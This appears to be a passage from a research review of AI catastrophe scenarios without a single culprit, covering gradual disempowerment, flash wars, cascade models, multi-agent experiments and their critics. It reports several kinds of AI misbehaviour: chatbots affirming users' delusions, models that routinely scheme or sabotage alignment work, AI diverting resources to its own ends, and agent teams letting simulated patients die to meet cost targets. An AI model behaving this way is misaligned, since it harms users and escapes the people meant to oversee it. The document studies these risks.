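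Restrictions on investment are a weaker explanation. Kulveit pointed out that it is hard to own a bit of everything in a radically changing economy. A co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that AI systems would face at least the same restrictions, and Davidson concluded that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. The rules would move wealth from one group of humans to another, which is again power concentration.

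Kulveit also argued that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when owners already rely on the state completely. Kulveit replied that wages limit the damage from losing property. A worker who loses all their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on capital, a single confiscation could do permanent harm. However, someone has to confiscate the property, and if that is a government under human control, the power has again passed to other people.

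The most direct route is ownership in name only. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings could strongly influence these taxes and spend the money, but today's king can do neither. People's investments could similarly grow in their name while AI systems decided how to use them. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet most companies still make money for them. Slippage would occur only if AI systems stopped responding to their owners' wishes or the owners stopped expressing any.

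Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing revolutions in America and France. On this view, the history looks more like an AI takeover that frightens other countries into surrender than like gradual disempowerment.

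The same reader found a better parallel in culture. French aristocrats read Voltaire because few writers were as witty, and he persuaded some of them to share power. But AI could make such wit common. If groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI-generated content, their content might still be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it.

The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. No one had to take the aristocrats' land, because most of the new wealth arose elsewhere. So even a slippage rate of zero protects only the assets that people already own. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the example shows one group of people displacing another. It would be a precedent for all humans losing power only if AI systems owned or controlled the new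 industries.

Owners might also give up control knowingly. A co-author imagined a powerful person agreeing to let an AI system do as it pleases with everything they own after a hundred years, in exchange for being rich until then. Each such deal would pressure others to accept similar ones, since those who refused might lose their position in the short term. This could happen without misalignment or theft, but it would require many owners to care little about what happens after their deals expire. Davidson, however, expects people with very long lives and a comfortable present to become more cautious.

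### Could the people at the top lose power too?

For all of humanity to lose control, heads of government and the people who run AI companies would have to lose it too. Davidson finds this step the hardest to believe. Like Shulman, he expects a few leaders with honest AI advisers to reach an agreement, and he adds that cooperation would be easier to sustain because they would deal with each other repeatedly. He cannot see what choice would force the American president, the Chinese leader and a few chief executives to give up power permanently.

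Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, because the person nominally in charge of a state or company often serves it more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems served the state as a whole, officials might approve decisions they had no real power to change. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case would not foresee their loss of power and change the systems' instructions. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people.

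One co-author pointed out that good advice may not be enough, since leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson thought this was more likely to make the future much worse than it could have been than to kill everyone. Two sides can also agree that cooperation would benefit both but not on how to divide the gains. Another co-author, David Duvenaud, conceded in a separate exchange that AI aligned with its designers might be enough to prevent such failures, but he worried that races to the bottom would still be hard to avoid because competition operates on so many levels at once.

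These replies make bad leadership and failed bargains plausible, but they don't explain why the last few powerful people would all lose control of systems that still obeyed them. The paper's argument is much stronger for ordinary citizens, who would lose their wages, their value as taxpayers and their ability to refuse orders. If the loss of power stopped there, most people would be as powerless as in the full scenario, but an identifiable group could still change course.

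### Davidson's own version of the scenario

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings large competitive advantages. People adopt beliefs that justify their actions. Some decide that an AI system has a right to its own projects, and others stop caring about what happens in 20 years.

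Customers don't want to hear that humanity is wasting its future, so companies sell AI that plays down the danger. The systems remain accurate on anything people can check quickly. A minority pays for more truthful AI, but everyone else treats the warnings as political attacks. People who share the minority's worries also use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Eventually anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99 per cent of what they produce to their own ends.

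The leaders fail to coordinate partly because they don't expect to die, so the loss hardly affects them. Also, one country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep an agreement without inspecting that system's code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because it can't verify that the inspecting AI won't pass secrets to its rival.

Davidson called this a coherent and interesting danger, but he doubted that misalignment would stay at the level the scenario requires. During the slow decline, people could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If the systems were fairly well aligned, they should make their successors better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the scenario would become one of power-seeking AI. A co-author answered that a solution might exist but reduce performance too much for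 companies under pressure to adopt it.

Davidson also attempted a version in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because it would criticise them and annoy their customers, and they eventually deceive themselves as well. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, since employees would have strong reasons to want honest advice and companies could use truthful models internally even if they sold other ones.

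### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI affects individual users' judgement. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation is not disempowering in this sense.

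Transcripts rarely reveal what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. Claude models screened the conversations and rated this potential in the relevant ones from none to severe. In a validation set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort a user's view of reality, applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases.

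In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In other conversations, it wrote out users' romantic messages in full and said when to send them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, people regretted actions they had delegated or otherwise showed that the actions did not fit their values. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

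The finding most relevant to gradual disempowerment is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If developers train models on such ratings, they could reward behaviour that weakens people's judgement, which is the problem with proxies that Christiano described. A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. The users' ratings are a small, real example of people choosing something that might reduce their control, though some may simply have wanted to defer.

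Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential also became more common in conversations that users had rated, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The data come from one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

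They separate the two ideas. Someone can receive bad advice from a chatbot while the economy and the state still need them, or have excellent judgement but live in a society that ignores them. They propose that teams of people and AI could connect the two. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and the AI shifts the values that the teams express, culture and the economy could drift before AI replaces anyone. The conversations don't show whether this is happening.

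### Evidence from missing office jobs

The labour market is a more direct test of whether institutions are starting to need people less. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. There were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million predicted, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

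Companies shrank their workforces mostly by hiring fewer people, so there were few layoffs to draw attention to the change. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while across the wider economy it had barely changed. This resembles the paper's prediction that employers will stop developing human skills they expect to automate.

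Besides AI, the researchers point to higher interest rates and companies correcting for their huge hiring during the pandemic as possible causes of the decline. Employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the very end of that month, too late to have started the decline, although AI could have prolonged it.

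The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier put it at roughly 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, so both estimates come from the same organisation. He used a different definition of white-collar work and extended the growth trend of 2015 to 2019, when employment in these sectors rose by 1.9 per cent a year. Those were boom years, so extending their trend makes any later slowdown look larger.

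The same sectors kept growing in economic output while employing fewer people, which is consistent with both the first step of gradual disempowerment and ordinary productivity growth. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that as companies and governments need people less, they will become less responsive to them, but job figures can't test that.

### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison works best if the decline is only relative, so that people remain safe and comfortable, and if the AI systems that replace them have lives that matter morally. The commoners who gained from the aristocracy's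 decline could enjoy what they gained. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which most economic activity serves goals that mean nothing to humans. If no AI system benefits from that activity either, nobody would gain from the human decline.

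## Breakdown from many interacting failures

The peaceful decline Barnett asks about requires markets, power grids and armies to keep working while people lose control of them. In other stories, these systems break down because each failure causes others before anyone can contain the damage.

### Flash wars

The flash war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is the simplest example, since one false alarm from a country's AI monitoring system is enough to set off mutual annihilation. In the version where human teams launch the retaliation, their orders to do so are public. This makes the threat more credible, which helps deter a real attack, but it also discourages the teams from questioning a false alarm.

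Suppose two countries each have a system with a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting an attack that isn't happening. If retaliation is automatic, the chance of a war within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If human teams ignore half of the false alarms, it falls to 39 per cent. If there are no human teams but a second detector must confirm each attack, and it wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 100, the chance is about 1 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and the last result depends on the detectors failing independently. Two detectors built on the same model might make the same mistake, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure.

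Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make the war less likely. He calls the war both an accident and the product of a RAAP, because a malfunction can kill everyone only if the countries deeply distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. Speed adds to the danger because a slower war gives people more chances to propose peace, though they might not take them. Critch also imagines a long war in which both sides reluctantly build ever deadlier robots until nobody is left.

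### Tight coupling and the flash crash

The sociologist Charles Perrow called disasters of this kind "normal accidents". In Chin's summary of the theory, minor failures in a complex and tightly coupled system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time or slack to intervene. A flash war is tightly coupled but not very complex, while the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was both complex and tightly coupled.

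Two US regulators traced the crash to a large investor who sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect a holding of shares against falling prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an algorithm set the pace of the sale at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the market was already falling and short of buyers, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* notes that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

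The 9 per cent limit keeps the seller to a small share of the market, but high volume does not always mean that many people want to buy. If nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster, which makes the traders more nervous. The programs can each follow their owners' instructions correctly and still drive the price down together.

The trouble spread from futures to individual shares. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The regulators considered the sale the main trigger, but CNNMoney (2010) reported that Waddell & Reed, the firm widely named as the seller, said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day. A price limit in one algorithm might have prevented this crash, but it would not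 have protected the market from another large order on a day when investors were nervous.

Prices recovered within hours, so the crash is better evidence that small failures can grow quickly than that they can cause permanent collapse. The banks, courts and power stations that the market depended on kept working. A catastrophe would have to damage the institutions that normally repair such failures.

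Critch suspects that tight coupling tends to increase, because people often fix a problem in a tightly coupled system by adding more tight connections. But he wants AI researchers to learn from "high-reliability organisations", which interest social scientists because these organisations run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Their record suggests that good procedures can prevent many of the accidents that Perrow's theory would predict.

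### The accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how lesser harms could accumulate until a civilisation can no longer recover from a shock. She contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with the decisive one, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

"Decisive" here describes the event and does not imply that anyone made a decision. In Kasirzadeh's main example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them, and no person has to approve this. The race ending of *AI 2027* has both a decision, when the committee votes, and a decisive event, when the AI releases biological weapons more than two years later.

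Her accumulative story, "the perfect storm", takes place in 2040. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

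Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse during the blackouts, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too suspicious to cooperate in restoring order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

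The story's trigger is too large to illustrate the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. A clearer example would show the same shock hitting two societies, with only the weaker one collapsing.

In a simple model of cascades, each failure directly causes an average of R further failures. If R is less than 1, a cascade that starts with one failure has an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, including the first.

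| Further failures caused by each failure (R) | Average total from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| Above 1 | No limit: some cascades never stop |

The same loss of resilience has little visible effect early on and an enormous effect later. Chance can also hide the danger, because a society could survive several shocks after passing the threshold and conclude that it was resilient. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution and R is 1.1, a cascade starting from a single failure still has about an 82 per cent chance of dying out.

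The model keeps R constant, but people repair damage and cut dangerous connections, which would lower R. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's general account allows for temporary recoveries, but the scenario doesn't describe any.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim about speed, but most economies recovered from it, so it does not show that a global crisis would be permanent. Her scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a serious possibility, but she says little about why survivors could not rebuild.

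Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as a strength because it is closer to reality than the paperclip story. She wants monitoring that would detect society approaching a threshold, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and test the models it would need. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a society is slowly weakening or going through temporary difficulties.

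### Too many emergencies at once

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research imagines a much quicker breakdown. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), the transition from AI that can transform the economy to superintelligence takes six months to three years. Developers can align the earlier systems well enough to give their owners a major strategic advantage, but they don't know how to align superintelligence reliably. Minor scheming by the models has become routine, and developers admit this but keep using them because they program so well.

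At least three companies are within six months of each other. The companies and the armed forces each have partial control of the technology, and it is unclear who is responsible for what. Almost everyone knows the situation is dangerous, but they have to act quickly on poor information. Each actor behaves plausibly given these pressures and blames somebody else for the race. For example, the companies point to foreign competitors or say the military would not have let them stop.

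Hobbhahn lists five ways this could end in catastrophe: a war, large-scale misuse by one group, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, or a takeover by rogue AI. Several of these involve a deliberate plan, but chaos determines which one happens first and leaves everyone unprepared for it.

If each of the five dangers had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 41 per cent. Eliminating one danger would lower this only to 34 per cent, whereas halving the chance of each would lower it to 23 per cent. Hobbhahn gives no such figures, but he finds the story unsatisfying because he can't identify one component that matters much more than the others.

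This story has so many possible endings that almost any AI disaster would fit it, which makes it hard to prove wrong, but its assumptions are more specific. People would be under much less pressure if one company had a long lead or if the transition took decades. Hobbhahn describes chaos as his median scenario for a catastrophe, though he thinks AI development could also go very well.

Institutions in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm have been losing strength for years before the crisis. Those in Hobbhahn's chaos scenario may be as strong as ever, but they were never equipped to handle several emergencies of this size at once.

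### Why people might not stop it

Both stories have to explain why people who can see a disaster coming don't prevent it. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025), Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest that a threat may weaken people's ability to respond to it. In their example, a criminal gang takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. Each success leaves fewer people able to act against the gang, which makes the next success easier.

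They divide the ability to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination, meaning that people need to understand the problem, have the means to act and be able to work together. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm damages all three. Disinformation makes it harder to understand events, blackouts take away the means to respond, and distrust prevents cooperation. Such damage is usually broad, so it also leaves people exposed to unrelated threats, much as HIV can make ordinary infections deadly.

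The spiral has a critical threshold, after which people can no longer control the threat without outside help. They may still have considerable power after crossing it. A country at war, for example, may lose so many factories that it can't replace its weapons, long before its army surrenders. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt therefore think that research on existential risk should focus less on the final disaster and more on the period before the threshold.

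Threats can also make people respond more strongly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government greatly expanded airport security and surveillance. The essay's examples, which include cults, burnout and failing companies, show that spirals are common among failures, but not how often a threat provokes an effective response instead. Such a response is most likely when the damage is obvious and leaves most institutions intact. It is less likely when the threat distorts people's understanding of what is happening, as the manipulation in Kasirzadeh's story does.

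Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they don't have "a tight argument" that most existential risks would involve a spiral. They think the best objection may be that humanity was never powerful enough, because it could not foresee or coordinate against the largest dangers. Hobbhahn's scenario is close to this, since its institutions are unprepared even before the crisis weakens anything.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

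Experiments with AI agents can test one claim in these stories, that a group may fail even if its members are individually well behaved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model and worked towards the same goals.

In the main test, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients whose sepsis it missed would die. The instructions required it to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

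Teams of agents sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Each programmer could complete its own part properly without checking whether the parts worked safely together, much as in Perrow's theory.

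The table shows how much each change improved on the basic team's results, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after statistically adjusting for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Change | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24 | 4 |
| Add a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
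| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the difference between a team and a single agent. This kind of adjustment can't prove what caused the difference, but the safety lead provides more direct evidence. Results improved greatly when the manager gave one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any part of it. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

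The explanation held up less well in a second test, where agents built a program to recommend news articles. Teams again did worse, this time at limiting misinformation, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models. But Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, 3 points. Testing, noticing and fixing problems consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A model's behaviour in one team was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even though the two tasks involved similar software and the same kind of team.

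### Agents that serve different people

The agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied served different users, unlike Srinivasan's, which shared a goal. Their 77 scenarios included a fully booked clinic, as well as the computing budget and software tests. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone else's routine appointment and then find that person a new one.

When patients gave their information over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for a single agent serving all the patients. When patients gave all the information in one call, the teams succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and the single agent in 97 per cent. This suggests that the GPT teams had trouble combining information from separate calls. Claude Opus 5 teams had a different problem. In 80 per cent of their failures with patients who gave information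 over several calls, some agent eventually had all the relevant facts, but the patient still did not get an appointment in time.

More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams did better when agents could share patient notes but not message each other directly. Clear instructions helped more. Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised success for Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent. The single agent had achieved 84 per cent.

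Another test came closer to tight coupling. Agents arranged a shared meal or trip in which one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often had not received it before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, the agent honoured 73 per cent of the requests, compared with 46 per cent when the attempts were repeated without it. The short delay prevented many of the failures without making the agents more capable or better intentioned.

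### From small teams to whole societies

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives unusually clear evidence that interaction alone can change a result. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, and each agent's prompt included a number. Groups using a model called Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents had the same number and 7.3 when their numbers differed. The researchers used the same set of prompts overall in both arrangements, so the improvement came from how they distributed the prompts among groups. Gemini agents improved in much the same way, but the numbers made no difference to agents using a model called Haiku.

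The effects of teamwork vary just as widely between tasks. The Decoder reports that researchers from Google and MIT ran 180 experiments in which teams of agents performed between 81 per cent better and 70 per cent worse than a single agent. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning shifted all three model families in the same direction, but only the GPT agents crowded onto one road.

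These studies make it hard to argue that safe individual systems guarantee a safe group. They are much weaker evidence of how often a society would fail. Many of the teams consisted of copies of one model, which are likely to make similar mistakes, while a society contains people and organisations with different interests and information. That variety could stop a mistake from spreading, or it could make agreement harder. Societies also have courts, regulators and a memory of past disasters. The researchers, however, could appoint a leader or rewrite every agent's instructions, which nobody can do for competing countries.

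The experiments also provide little evidence about how damage accumulates. Each attempt starts afresh, so a team that mishandles one patient loses no money, members or trust before the next. To test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, researchers could let early failures carry over, apply the same shock after different amounts of damage and see whether recovery suddenly becomes much less likely. The result would still depend on how quickly the simulated people could repair the damage, which researchers would have to estimate from real crises.

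## Whether stories without a culprit leave out the people who decide

Agentless stories explain catastrophe by competition, drift or cascading failures. Critics object that people's decisions drive all of these. Executives replace staff, ministers relax rules and investors fund the company that hurries. A story that attributes everything to "competitive pressure" can obscure these choices, and readers may conclude that nobody could have acted differently.

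### A few organisations behind most of the danger

Luke Kemp, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, argues that a very small number of secretive, rich and powerful groups produce nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, according to the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*. He calls these groups "agents of doom". CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, quotes his view that the common source of these dangers is "secretive, unchecked, power". If Kemp is right, a story in which "humanity" loses control is misleading, because most people never had any control over these technologies.

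Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the dominant approach to research on existential risk serves the interests of elites who contribute to the danger. They also argue that it appears committed to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. The charge of determinism applies to agentless stories, but it applies equally to a scenario in which one company builds superintelligence on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone else does.

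Kemp's count is roughly right for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and only a handful of other American and Chinese companies are developing comparable models. The count also fits nuclear weapons, since nine states have them. It fits climate change less well, because billions of people burn the fuel that energy companies sell.

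However, we can't infer from the small number of producers what would happen if one of them stopped. Three companies can race each other as hard as thirty, and one that dropped out might lose its customers to the other two. The number matters more for coordination, because three companies can reach an agreement more easily than thirty, and a government can watch them more closely. Even in Critch's production web, where nearly every industry takes part, a few companies might make most of the management software.

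Kemp also blames the character of rulers. He thinks that societies built on domination, which he calls Goliaths, require rulers who are narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative, and that corporations and algorithms increasingly resemble such people. This part of his argument is also structural, because if a system requires such rulers, one who is removed will probably be replaced by another.

### Missing resistance

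In August 2026, Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made a similar criticism of two stories, Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and the gradual disempowerment of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that all the feedback in them reinforces the danger, while real societies also have feedback that counteracts it, as when job losses lead to protests and then to laws that slow the losses.

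He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People can therefore choose both when they create a technology and when they adopt it.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines two hostile blocs: "AI loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

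He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and might absorb job losses better than the United States, which relies largely on voluntary measures. The Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in this respect, because it includes a conflict between the United States and China.

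Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but they assume that AI would help security forces contain it. That assumption follows from their argument that people lose leverage once institutions no longer need them. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI while studios still needed writers. So the disagreement is partly about whether people would win lasting protections before they lost their bargaining power. The Luddites resisted early, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

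Differences between countries can also make matters worse. In Critch's production web, for example, governments compete to relax their rules. Resistance might lead a frightened government to automate its police faster. Jedlička himself expects a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI causes a sudden break in society, perhaps before such AI exists. His critique therefore adds possible futures, including violent ones, but does not show that catastrophe is less likely.

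His discussion of self-fulfilling beliefs strengthens the original charge. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. The belief that nobody can stop an AI race could work the same way, because a company that expects its competitors to rush has more reason to rush. Telling people that the race is unstoppable might therefore help to keep it going.

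### One event at two levels

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* responds to part of this charge. Critch offers two explanations of how the production web destroys humanity. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each play a significant role in the disaster, but none is primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, the pressure to produce more leads to processes that gradually exclude people from control and finally from existence. Critch thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

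The two explanations suggest different remedies. One is to make sure that every agent strongly prefers not to marginalise or kill people. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and give the agents more cooperative ways to deal with each other. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but says researchers still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable.

This answers the claim that a structural explanation denies human choice, since both explanations can be true of the same event, but it leaves the complaint about emphasis unanswered. The production web has companies, boards and regulators, but the story never shows anyone in them weighing a decision and choosing badly. Critch also draws on the sociological idea of a field, a social setting in which the surrounding structure explains what people do, "rather than freedom or chance", while Jedlička wants to restore some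 of that freedom to the explanation.

Reviewers of Critch's essay disagreed about its emphasis too. One, who has all their alignment mentees study it, valued it for showing that catastrophe does not require an agent to take over the world. Another thought the biggest problems do involve agency, so they called the essay a distraction and sided with Kosoy and Christiano, who were mainly concerned with misaligned AI systems. An agentless story can therefore draw attention away from dangerous AI agents as well as from powerful people.

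Gilbert's explanation by roles falls between the two levels. A monopoly or a regulator has certain powers and incentives no matter who runs it. In a comment posted as tkgilbert, he says multipolar failure would most likely come from particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. He rejects the idea that Enlightenment values will automatically keep people free.

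Roles make responsibility easier to assign than impersonal forces do. If a regulator has the power to break up a dangerous monopoly and does nothing, it has failed at its job. But two regulators with the same powers can use them differently, so the more discretion a role allows, the more the outcome depends on the person who fills it.

### Ten actors and one mistake

A simple model shows how both levels can matter. Suppose ten actors each hold back from a dangerous step with probability 0.9, and a disaster follows if any one of them takes it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the risk of disaster is about 65 per cent.

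| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Ten actors, each holding back with probability 0.9 | 65% |
| The same ten, but one is perfectly safe | 61% |
| Ten actors, each holding back with probability 0.99 | 10% |
| Three actors, each holding back with probability 0.9 | 27% |
| One actor, holding back with probability 0.9 | 10% |
| A committee of ten that needs six votes to take the step | 0.015% |

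Making one of the ten actors perfectly safe hardly reduces the risk, because the other nine can still cause the disaster. Ten very careful actors together are about as dangerous as one moderately careful actor. With three actors, the risk is 27 per cent, which is far below the 65 per cent for ten but still nearly three times the risk from a single actor. This supports Kemp's interest in how few organisations are involved.

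In the last row, each of the ten people votes for the dangerous step with probability 0.1. They are no more cautious than the ten separate actors, but six of them have to make the same mistake before the step is taken. This difference in how their choices are combined reduces the risk from 65 per cent to almost none. The committee in *AI 2027* is not protected in this way, because its members hear the same arguments about China and are much more evenly divided.

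In the model, the actors decide independently, but real competitors respond to each other and to shared pressures. Suppose pressure is low half of the time, when each actor holds back with probability 0.99, and high the other half, when the probability is 0.81. The average probability is still 0.9, but the risk is now 49 per cent. Making one actor perfectly safe lowers the risk to 47 per cent, while preventing the periods of high pressure lowers it to 10 per cent. If fear of being overtaken reduces every actor's probability of holding back from 0.9 to 0.8, the risk in the original model rises to 89 per cent.

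The model also assumes that one actor's failure is enough to cause disaster. That fits a flash war or the publication of a dangerous AI model's weights, but not gradual disempowerment, which would require people to lose influence in most of the world's powerful institutions. If disaster required all ten actors to fail, one reliable actor would prevent it. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes would therefore offer much more protection against a gradual loss of control than against a war that any one country could start.

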